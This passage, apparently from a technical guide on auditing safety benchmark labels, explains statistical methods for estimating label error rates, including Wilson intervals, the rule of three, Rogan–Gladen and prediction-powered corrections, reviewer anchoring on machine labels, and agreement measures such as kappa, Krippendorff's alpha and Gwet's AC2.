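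A practical way to allow for clusters is to resample them. The analyst draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and then recalculates the result. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. Chen and colleagues did this for the scores of the models they tested, first with the 300 pairs as clusters and then with 43 families of pairs that shared a template.

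In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used the same method for a safety benchmark that tests whether AI agents recognize risks and act on them. The benchmark's 1,249 items are variations on 157 recorded tasks, so they resampled the tasks rather than the items. The method works equally well for an audit's error rate.

Both the interval from 93.6% to 95.0% and the wider one apply to the balanced mix of categories that the reviewers saw. Reading ten times as many items, still with equal samples from each category, would narrow the interval but would not bring it closer to the weighted error rate.

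### What a hundred items can show

Results for a single category are much less certain than the overall figure. If 94 out of 100 pictures in a category pass, the usual formula gives a margin of 4.7 points, or an interval from 89.3% to 98.7%. That formula is unreliable for small samples when the share is close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is better because it includes every true rate for which the observed result would be within 1.96 standard errors of the expected one. For 94 out of 100, it runs from about 87.5% to 97.2%, so the category's error rate could plausibly be as low as 3% or as high as 12%.

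Comparisons between categories are also easy to overinterpret. If all 15 SafeAtlas-VL categories had a true error rate of 5.7%, samples of 100 pictures from each would typically show about two errors in the best category and ten in the worst by chance. An auditor who saw ten errors in one category should look at what went wrong and perhaps read another hundred items before concluding that it is worse than the others. To estimate an error rate of about 5.7% to within 2 percentage points, reviewers need to read about 500 independent items in each category, or more than 7,700 for all 15.

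### When reviewers find no errors

The usual margin-of-error formula fails when a sample has no errors, because it gives a margin of zero around an error rate of zero. If reviewers find no errors in n items, the rule of three puts the true error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/n. A hundred items without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. In the GuardSet audit, one reviewer agreed with all 128 labels, which puts the limit at 2.3%.

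Ding and Wu apply the rule to the 40 tasks they sampled from the 1,134 that the model had marked as consistent. They found no errors in the sample, so the upper limit on the error rate is 7.5%. Up to about 85 labels in this stratum could therefore be wrong, compared with the estimate of 12 for all the strata together.

The largest stratum alone could contribute about 6 points to the error rate, but the variance formula misses this because a stratum with no observed errors adds nothing to the estimated variance. The formula gives a margin of only 1.1 points around the 0.85% estimate, which would put the error rate below 2%. Ding and Wu rightly do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, and they did not subtract estimated errors from their counts of inconsistent tasks. With 66 correct labels from the largest stratum instead of 40, the upper limit on that stratum's error rate would have been 4.5%.

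The rule is useless for very small samples. Ding and Wu's smallest category has nine tasks, and reviewers found no errors in the three they read, so the rule gives an upper limit of 100% on the error rate. An exact calculation that accounts for the category's size shows that up to four of the nine tasks could still be wrong.

SynthAVE has a similar gap. Scarinci and colleagues derive their 95% interval for the accuracy of the corrected labels, 96.7% to 99.0%, only from the 12 errors among the 300 cases with some dissent. This treats the error rate among unanimous cases as zero, although 100 correct labels are compatible with a rate of up to 3%. If it were 3%, the error rate of the corrected dataset would be 3.2% instead of 2.1%. The dataset would still be good, but the published interval is somewhat too narrow.

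### Samples that concentrate on doubtful items

In SynthAVE, the expert read every disputed case, where most of the errors were, and corrected 946 labels. The expert also read a random sample of the rest, which made it possible to estimate how many errors remained.

This works only if disagreement between judges is a good sign of errors. In SynthAVE it was, since labels that the majority disputed were wrong about 28 times as often as those it endorsed. But the 21 judges made many of the same mistakes, and Scarinci and colleagues estimate that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Agreement between two answers from the same model with the same prompt, as in the CyberGym audit, is even weaker evidence that a label is right. The model's two answers matched on both of the wrong labels that Ding and Wu found.

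Shang and colleagues also found that judge models matched human reviewers more often when the judges agreed with each other. In AURA-Eval, judge models label an agent's next action, including whether it is safe. To test these labels, three reviewers independently labelled each of 243 samples, which the team chose to include unanimous, majority and split verdicts from a panel of five judges. The panel and the reviewers both produced a usable label in 226 cases, and their labels matched in 76.5% of them. Where the panel was unanimous, they matched 97.7% of the time.

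For the safety of the action, the benchmark's main result, the labels matched in 66 of 84 cases, or 78.6% (Wilson interval 68.7% to 86.0%). The match was 97.4% where the panel of judges was unanimous, which implies about 63% where it was not. The overall rate for a larger set of labels would therefore depend mainly on how often the panel is unanimous. It would be about 90% if the panel were unanimous on 80% of the labels, and about 80% if it were unanimous on half. If difficult cases were more common in the audit than in the benchmark, 78.6% would understate the benchmark's match rate. The two separate rates are more useful because a team can apply them to its own mix of cases.

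An audit of only doubtful items has no such remedy. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) created a dataset called AIMS by relabelling difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection of training and test data that *WildGuard* (2024) introduced for safety filters. They trained three copies of a classifier on a tenth of the English training prompts and ran them on the rest. They then selected prompts to which the classifiers gave an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

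Six university students labelled these prompts without seeing the original labels. They used a four-point scale, which Ferrao and colleagues reduced to safe and harmful. The new labels matched the original ones for about 72% of the prompts. The students labelled 15.2% of all the prompts harmful when the original label was safe, and 12.3% safe when the original label was harmful.

The prompts behind the 28% figure were difficult by design, so it should not be read as the share of WildGuardMix that is mislabelled. Of these prompts, 70.1% were adversarial, meaning they were worded to get past a model's safeguards. The students changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of the others. They also disagreed with one another fairly often, so not every mismatch is an error in the original label.

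Ferrao and colleagues removed 222 of the 1,946 labels they had collected, mostly because students had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label. The match with the original labels might have been even lower if the students had been forced to label the ambiguous prompts.

Ferrao and colleagues tested whether the new labels were better for training a filter. They trained one version on the original labels and another on the new ones, keeping the prompts and everything else the same. The new labels raised the filter's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. This suggests the students' labels were an improvement, but the gain is too small to show that most of the labels they changed had been clear mistakes.

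The selection also left out some of the most likely mistakes. If an obviously harmless prompt is labeled "harmful", a good classifier will probably give it a very low probability of harm, so the prompt will fall outside the range that Ferrao and colleagues chose. Searching for uncertain predictions mostly finds borderline prompts, so a better way to find clear labeling mistakes is to look for prompts where a high-confidence prediction contradicts the label.

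The 72% can't be reweighted to give a figure for WildGuardMix as a whole, because prompts outside the range had no chance of selection. If a twentieth of the prompts were in the range, the overall match would depend almost entirely on prompts that the students never read. It would be about 94% if 95% of the labels elsewhere matched the students' judgement, and about 84% if only 85% did. If the same students had also labelled 300 random prompts from outside the range, Ferrao and colleagues could have estimated the overall match to within about 3 or 4 points.

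## Reviewers' own errors and the effect of showing them the machine's label

The calculations so far assume that the reviewers are right, but reviewers miss some wrong labels and reject some correct ones. Reading more items doesn't reduce either kind of mistake. Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and their correction also works for audits.

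### From the observed error rate to the true one

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer catches. The reviewer's specificity is the share of right labels that the reviewer accepts. Suppose a share t of the labels is wrong. The rejected items are then the wrong labels that the reviewer catches, plus the right labels that the reviewer rejects by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

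Solving for t gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The audit of SafeAtlas-VL found an error rate of 5.7%. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers were wrong, so the reviewer rates below are assumptions. If the reviewers caught 60% of the errors and wrongly rejected 1% of the good instances, the true error rate is 0.047/0.59, or about 8.0%. If they caught 90% and wrongly rejected 3%, the true rate is 0.027/0.87, or about 3.1%.

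The counts show why the two answers are so far apart. The reviewers rejected about 257 of 4,500 instances. Under the first assumption, about 358 instances were actually wrong, and the reviewers caught 215 of them and rejected about 41 correct ones. Under the second, only about 140 were wrong, and slightly more than half of the rejections were mistakes.

| Share of errors caught | No good instances rejected | 1% rejected | 3% rejected |
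|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.1% |

All nine of these true rates are consistent with an observed rate of 5.7%. Small changes in specificity change the estimated true rate a lot because nearly all the instances are good, so even a low rate of wrongful rejection means many good instances are counted as errors. Reviewers who wrongly rejected 5.7% of good instances would report a 5.7% error rate for a perfect dataset. If the formula gives a negative number, the assumed specificity is probably too low for that audit.

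### Measuring how often reviewers are wrong

An auditor can measure sensitivity by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did this with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and included several kinds of error.

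Participants caught 82% of typing errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. The overall share of errors that reviewers catch therefore depends on the mix of errors. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good labels, an observed error rate of 5.7% corresponds to a true error rate of 5.8% when they catch 82% of errors, and 15.7% when they catch 31%.

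Real mistakes from a pilot make better planted errors than obvious ones, because they resemble the mistakes the pipeline makes. An auditor who plants a picture of a rifle labelled as fraud will learn how well reviewers notice blunders. Planting a few errors probably does not change reviewers' behaviour much. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven.

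Specificity also varies between items. One of the figures was technically right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Planting easy examples of good labels would not have revealed this.

Alternatively, an expert can review a random sample of the reviewers' decisions. The sample has to include items the reviewers accepted, because any errors they missed are among those items. In the SafeAtlas-VL example, an expert could reread all 257 rejected instances and 300 of the accepted ones. If the reviewers had caught 60% of errors and wrongly rejected 1% of good instances, the expert would uphold about 84% of the rejections and find about ten errors among the 300 accepted instances. If they had caught 90% of errors and wrongly rejected 3% of good instances, the expert would uphold about 49%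 of the rejections and find about one error among the 300.

The auditor can also calculate the true rate directly from the expert's results, by treating accepted and rejected instances as two strata and weighting each one's rate by its size. But this relies on the expert's judgement, and a second expert might arrive at a different rate for items with several defensible labels.

### Correcting a judge model's count

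The same formula can correct a judge model's count of unsafe items. Sensitivity is then the share of unsafe items that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe items that it does not flag.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators with human labels on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated attack. People labelled 48 responses (4.6%) harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, missed three of these and flagged 20 others, for a total of 65 (6.3%). A classifier from the HarmBench project missed 21 and flagged six others, for a total of 33 (3.2%).

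OpenAI's moderation filter estimated the harmful share at 5.6%, closer to the true share than Llama Guard 3's estimate, although it found only 13 of the 48 harmful responses. It also flagged 45 harmless responses, which nearly offset the 35 harmful ones it missed. A judge can therefore get the overall rate about right while misclassifying most of the unsafe items.

Llama Guard 3 had a sensitivity of 45/48 (93.8%) and a specificity of 972/992 (98.0%). The formula necessarily turns 6.3% back into 4.6% here, because these rates come from the same responses. The correction is useful when the judge labels a much larger collection that nobody has time to read. If it flagged 10% of a new collection with the same sensitivity and specificity, the corrected share would be 8.7%.

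Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and add an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The variance is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

Here p is the share of n items that the judge flags, and t is the corrected share. The sensitivity s₁ comes from m₁ items that people labelled unsafe, and the specificity s₀ from m₀ items that people labelled safe. Having the judge label more items shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on how many items people have labelled.

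Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the human labels differently. It takes the judge's rate in the large collection and corrects it by the judge's average error in a sample that people have labelled:

PPI estimate = judge's rate in the large collection + (human rate − judge's rate) in the sample

Llama Guard 3 counted 1.6 percentage points too many in the 1,040 responses, so PPI would subtract 1.6 points from its rate elsewhere. A tuned version starts from the human rate and gives the judge a weight:

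tuned estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate in the large collection − judge's rate in the sample)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. With a suitable weight, its variance is no higher than that of an estimate from human labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no labels, tuned PPI with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to a stratified estimate, which estimates the human rate separately for each judge verdict and then weights the two rates. In the Llama Guard example, 69% of flagged responses were harmful, compared with 0.3% of the others.

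The table compares the methods for a hypothetical case in which people label 1,040 random responses and Llama Guard 3 labels another 100,000 from the same source. It assumes the error rates above and uses the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues.

| Method | 95% margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.0 |
| PPI without tuning | ±0.9 |
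| Tuned PPI | ±0.8 |

With tuned PPI, fewer than 400 human labels would give the same precision as 1,040 human labels alone. This fits the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's verdicts explain. Here R² is 0.63. The reduction is worthwhile, though people still have to label hundreds of items.

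### When the corrections become unstable or biased

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe items equally often. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, J is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

In simulations with judges this weak, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. They then tested the methods on human votes between three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and used 10% of the votes for calibration. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, so the widest covered almost the entire 100-point scale. The judges' uncorrected rates were also unreliable,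 since for some pairs their intervals never contained the true value.

Tuned PPI works better with a poor judge because it can give the judge almost no weight, which leaves roughly the estimate that the human labels would give alone. Rogan–Gladen can't reduce the judge's weight in this way. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges on similar chatbot data was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

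Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the share of unsafe items differs between the human-labelled sample and the large collection. Suppose Llama Guard 3 flags 10% of the new collection and keeps the sensitivity and specificity it had on the 1,040 responses. Rogan–Gladen then gives the true share of unsafe items, 8.7%. PPI without tuning gives 8.4%. Tuned PPI gives 7.2% because it applies the rate from the old sample, where 69% of flagged items were unsafe. That rate is too low for the new collection, where unsafe items are more common and so make up a larger share of those flagged.

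But a judge's sensitivity and specificity often change too. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judge models mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With one of the judges, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used a shared set of error rates for both, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

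Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Tuned PPI correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval and making weaker claims when J is low, which seems right, since no method made this comparison reliable.

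Judges can easily vary in this way on safety datasets. Qwen3Guard, the text-only judge for SafeAtlas-VL, will probably miss more unsafe requests when the danger is in the picture rather than the wording. A sensitivity measured mostly on requests with dangerous wording would then be too high for requests where the danger is in the picture.

PPI requires predictions that do not depend on the human labels used for the correction. In one simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using the same 200 labels to fit the predictor and to correct it produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Predicting each item with a model fitted to other items raised this to 94.0%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a predictor looks too accurate on its own training data, which makes the intervals too narrow. A team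 that rewrites its judge's instructions until they match the audit sample risks the same error, and should set some human labels aside.

Rare harms also make estimation difficult. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) tested a related method that uses predictions to choose which items people label. On a dataset of rare events, the method's intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. If only two of the 300 items that people label are unsafe, the labels provide very little evidence about how often the judge misses unsafe ones.

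Tuned PPI is usually the better choice when reviewers read a random sample of the dataset. Rogan–Gladen is useful when J is high and the error rates come from another source, such as planted errors. Both methods need reliable human labels, which an auditor may not have if the reviewers saw the judge's answer first. In the Llama Guard example, reviewers who accepted half of the judge's mistakes would have counted about 56 harmful responses instead of 48. The correction would then have removed only about half of the judge's error.

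### What happens when reviewers see the machine's label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested for it with 410 reviewers recruited online, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five reviewers read each excerpt.

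A control group worked without suggestions, and three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen. One of the three saw a list of suggested tags, another saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and for the third the software had already highlighted the suggested answers. Each reviewer was in only one group.

In the control group, which did not see GPT-4's labels, 40% of those labels were chosen by a majority of the five reviewers. When reviewers saw the labels as suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the software presented them. The share chosen by all five reviewers was 8% in the control group and 38% when the answers were already highlighted. Telling reviewers that the suggestions came from an AI did little to reduce this effect.

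Schroeder and colleagues then used the reviewers' majority labels to score GPT-4, as someone building a benchmark might. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of reviewers who had seen its suggestions as a list. The largest increase, from 0.20 to 0.76, was for a label about health education and support. The results were similar when Llama 3.1 made the suggestions, with an average increase of 0.35.

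The change also affected the conclusions one would draw from the labels. Reviewers in the control group found four excerpts in which people based their decisions on data, while those who saw the list found 19, so the second set of labels would make this motive seem much more common.

It is unclear how much of this was harmful. Choosing from 20 labels makes it easy to overlook one, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded reviewers of labels that did apply. The control group's labels may also have been wrong, since agreement between reviewers in a preliminary test was only low or moderate. Even if the suggestions improved the labels, the higher F1 score would not be a fair measure of GPT-4, because GPT-4 had influenced the labels it was scored against.

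The anchored labels might also favour other models. Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 against the control group and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models agreed with each other more than with those reviewers. A benchmark made with GPT-4's suggestions could therefore overstate how well other models match people.

Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so their experiment shows how often people missed an AI's errors, but not how many they missed because they had seen its answer. It does show how the design of a review can change the result. Besides varying the first three figures, they randomly chose half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and half to be eligible for a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

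Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their sensitivity fell and their specificity rose. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the effect would not have been visible from accuracy alone. An audit that requires a written reason for every rejection but none for an acceptance may get a lower error rate for the same reason. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the labels and others correct them. The bonus made no clear difference.

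People with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptics, even after allowing for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a reason to include outside reviewers, since people who build a dataset with models may trust those models more than others do.

Neither experiment used safety labels, so the size of the effect on a safety audit is unknown. Trained reviewers with precise definitions would probably follow suggestions less often than the reviewers in the New York task did. But levels such as *boundary uncertain* are at least as open to interpretation as the labels for those conversations, and a suggestion may have more influence when several answers seem reasonable.

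The reviewers in the SafeAtlas-VL audit must have known each item's assigned category, since Wang and colleagues had them check whether the item fitted it. Agreeing that a picture fits "weapons" is easier than choosing that category from a list of 15. Anchoring on the assigned category would have reduced the share of errors the reviewers caught, so the true error rate may be higher than 5.7%, unless they also rejected many good items.

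The two checks of ATBench, the dataset of agent records, are consistent with anchoring. When Li and colleagues' reviewers could keep or change the existing labels, they changed 13.5% of the failure-mode labels. Three other people later labelled 50 records independently and differed from the corrected labels nearly a third of the time. Reviewers who start from an existing label are more likely to accept one that is nearly right, but similar definitions for different failure modes could also explain the results without any anchoring.

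### Making a blind judgement first

The main argument for showing the machine label is that it saves time. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, asked two reviewers to check a model's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities in 40 Polish texts. Agreement between the reviewers, and between each reviewer and the model, was 70% to 80%. When the reviewers worked without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the task took about 50% longer. The team therefore showed the labels for the next 160 texts.

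That is reasonable evidence that suggestions save time on a task with 24 answers per text, but two reviewers and 40 texts cannot show that anchoring is harmless. Suggestions also don't always save time. The New York reviewers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's. An extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the increase.

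Suggestions can also help reviewers find things they would have overlooked. In *ROBoto2* (2025), experts assessed the risk of bias in clinical trials with a model's help and reported using the time they saved to look for relevant evidence. The paper acknowledges that seeing the model's output may have influenced their answers and leaves measuring the effect to future work.

A good compromise is to have reviewers record their own label before they see the machine's. Blind labelling should catch more errors, but it also counts some good labels as errors, because the reviewer and the machine may choose different labels that are both defensible. Showing reviewers the machine's label afterwards lets them decide whether it is also acceptable, which corrects some of these mistakes.

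In the MIRROR audit, one of the benchmark's authors did both steps, and the second reduced the error rate about fortyfold. Some of that drop is surely justified, but some could come from the reviewer giving the machine label the benefit of the doubt. The published totals are not enough to separate the two.

The auditor therefore needs to save both the blind labels, to measure how well the machine matches people, and the revised labels, to repair the dataset. If the software shows the machine's label only when it differs from the reviewer's, any reviewer who switches to the machine's label will increase the agreement. A second reviewer can check these changes by choosing between the two labels without knowing which came from the machine.

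*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used a similar division of work to label what short texts in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. Reviewers made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then checked some labels at random and some where the model and the reviewer disagreed, which could reveal overlooked cases. If a case remained ambiguous, the expert kept the reviewer's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule limits the model's influence but probably also leaves some of the reviewers' mistakes uncorrected. Only the random checks could give an unbiased estimate of how often the reviewers were wrong.

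Anchoring can also return at a later stage. In the procedure from *Guarding with Judgment*, three new reviewers vote on each disputed label after a lead adjudicator and a model have each proposed a resolution. If the voters know which proposal came from the lead adjudicator, or see that both proposals are the same, they may accept that resolution without judging the label themselves. Mixing in proposals that the team knows to be wrong would show how often this happens.

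A team that cannot run both steps for every item can still measure the effect of showing the label by randomly assigning items to two groups. Reviewers would see the machine label from the start in one group and only after a first judgement in the other, then make a final decision by the same criterion in both. If the final error rate were 6% in the first group and 9% in the second, the three-point gap would estimate how much showing the label early had lowered the measured error rate. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take more than 1,000 items in each group. The SafeAtlas-VL reviewers checked 4,500 items, which would be enough.

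## Measuring agreement on ordered labels

An error rate counts every wrong label equally, even though in a graded scheme a label one level too high is a smaller mistake than one four levels too high. Blind labelling also leaves the auditor with two sets of labels, and often neither can be treated as the truth. Measures of agreement describe how close the two sets are, whether they come from two reviewers or from a reviewer and a model. The choice of measure matters a lot, because the same labels can score 0.15 on one and 0.99 on another.

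### Matches and distances

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two labels are identical. Within-one agreement is the share on which they differ by at most one level. Mean absolute error is the average number of levels between the two labels. It measures error only if one of the labels is known to be right, so between two reviewers it shows only how far apart their labels are on average.

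All three are easy to understand, but they depend on the number of levels. Two people who picked levels at random would be within one level of each other 52% of the time on a five-level scale and 78% on a three-level scale. A reviewer who gave every item the middle level of a three-level scale would never be more than one level off. A high rate of agreement within one level on a short scale is therefore weak evidence that anyone read the items carefully.

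### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares exact agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ aᵢbᵢ

Here pₒ is the exact agreement, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of items the two reviewers label i. The expected agreement pₑ is what they would reach if they kept those shares but assigned the labels without looking at the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

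Suppose two reviewers check 100 items. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts, so they agree on 92%. Each accepts 94% of the items, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. Kappa is (0.920 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

Both numbers are accurate. The reviewers agreed about most items because most items are fine, but they agreed on only 2 of the 10 that at least one of them rejected. The 92% offers some reassurance that the dataset is mostly good, but the 0.29 is more relevant to anyone who plans to delete the items that one reviewer rejected.

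The rarer a label is, the harder it is to get a high kappa. For *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a second radiologist relabeled all 865 answer options in a medical benchmark without seeing the original labels. About a third of the options were labeled "high-risk" and a tenth "unsafe". If the second radiologist used each label as often as the first did and matched the first on 92% of options, kappa would be 0.82 for "high-risk" and 0.55 for "unsafe".

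Wind and colleagues report kappa, percent agreement and a prevalence-adjusted kappa. For two labels, the adjusted version is 2pₒ − 1, which gives 0.84 for the 100 items above. It assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so it only rescales exact agreement. It helps show that a low kappa can occur with few disagreements, but it gives no extra information about the rare label.

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, ran into this problem when they validated a benchmark of 3,801 requests that combine pictures and text. GPT-4o had graded the requests' severity on four levels and labelled several qualities of the models' responses. To check its labels, 35 reviewers each labelled 20 samples. GPT-4o matched the reviewers' majority on 93.9% of the severity levels and 93.3% of the labels for whether a response was relevant to the request. Kappa was 0.90 for severity but only 0.63 for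 relevance.

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 180 items, in which case the raw difference is one item. The gap in kappa comes from the expected agreement. Solving the formula for pₑ gives about 38% for severity and 82% for relevance. The 82% would arise if GPT-4o and the reviewers each called 90% of the responses relevant. Each would then have called 18 of the 180 irrelevant, and they would have agreed on only 12 of those.

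Shi and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to the imbalance, which only partly explains it. Their labels for whether a response used the text of the request were even more unbalanced, with an expected agreement of about 88%, yet kappa was 0.95 because GPT-4o matched the majority on 99.4% of items. Imbalance makes each mismatch lower kappa by more, but a low kappa still requires mismatches. On relevance, GPT-4o would have missed about a third of the responses that the reviewers called irrelevant.

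Shi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o's judgement is comparable to that of human experts. In their validation, however, they compare it only with a majority vote and do not report how well individual reviewers agreed with each other, which is the natural standard for that claim.

### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a difference of one level and a difference of four as equally bad. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on its size:

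weighted κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of levels. The observed share oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one reviewer puts at level i and the other at level j, and the expected share eᵢⱼ is aᵢbⱼ. In quadratic weighted kappa, the penalty on a scale with k levels is:

wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

On five levels, a difference of one level costs 1/16 as much as a difference of four.

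Suppose two reviewers each use five levels equally often, match on half the items, and differ by one level on the rest. They would match on 20% of items by chance, so ordinary kappa is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.38. Quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared differences, which average 0.5 here and would average 4 if labels were assigned at random, so it is 1 − 0.5/4, or about 0.88. With linear weights, which count a difference of two levels twice as much as a difference of one, kappa is 0.69.

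Depending on the weights, a paper could calculate kappa correctly and report either weak or excellent agreement for these labels, so it should state the weights it used. For SafeAtlas-VL, the 52.5% exact match would correspond to an unweighted kappa of 0.41 if the reviewers and the machine both used the five levels equally often.

Quadratic weighted kappa is suitable when small differences are harmless, which depends on what the levels are used for. Suppose one reviewer uses levels 1 to 4 equally often and another always chooses one level higher. They never agree, and ordinary kappa is −0.23, yet quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. A developer who blocks everything from level 3 upwards would block half the items using the first reviewer's labels and three quarters using the second's. An auditor should therefore also compare how often each reviewer uses each level, or calculate agreement on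 which items to block.

### More reviewers and uneven levels

Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers and allows for missing labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The observed disagreement Dₒ is the average squared distance between labels that different reviewers gave the same item. The expected disagreement Dₑ is the average squared distance between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. In the ordinal version, the distance between levels c and d depends on how often reviewers used them and the levels between them:

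distance = (n_c + … + n_d) − (n_c + n_d)/2

Here n_c is the number of times reviewers used level c, and the first bracket is the sum of the counts from c to d. The distance between two neighbouring levels therefore increases with how often reviewers use them. If reviewers use all the levels equally, the steps are equal.

Gwet's AC2 also works with several reviewers and with weights, but estimates chance agreement differently:

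AC2 = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = T × Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) / (k(k − 1))

The weighted agreement pₐ gives full credit for labels that match and partial credit for labels that are close. With quadratic weights, the credit for a pair of labels is 1 − wᵢⱼ. T is the sum of these credits over all pairs of levels, and πᵢ is the average share of labels at level i. When nearly all the labels are at one level, AC2's estimate of chance agreement approaches zero, while kappa's approaches one.

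The table applies all the measures to 100 items with two reviewers. The "mostly lowest level" case uses a five-level scale. The reviewers agree on level 1 for 84 items and on level 2 for 2 items. On the other 14, one reviewer chooses level 1 and the other level 2, with each reviewer choosing the higher level 7 times. AC2 uses quadratic weights.

| Measure | Rare errors | Five even levels | Mostly lowest level | One level higher |
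|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 92% | 50% | 86% | 0% |
| Within-one agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| AC2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Weighted kappa, alpha and AC2 are all 0.88 when reviewers use the levels evenly, but they differ when most labels fall at one level. AC2 measures disagreement against the full length of the scale, so confusing levels 1 and 2 barely lowers it. Alpha measures disagreement against the spread of the labels reviewers gave. If reviewers rarely go above level 2, their task is almost entirely to tell 1 from 2, so alpha is low when they often confuse the two.

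### High AC2 and low alpha in a study of eight models

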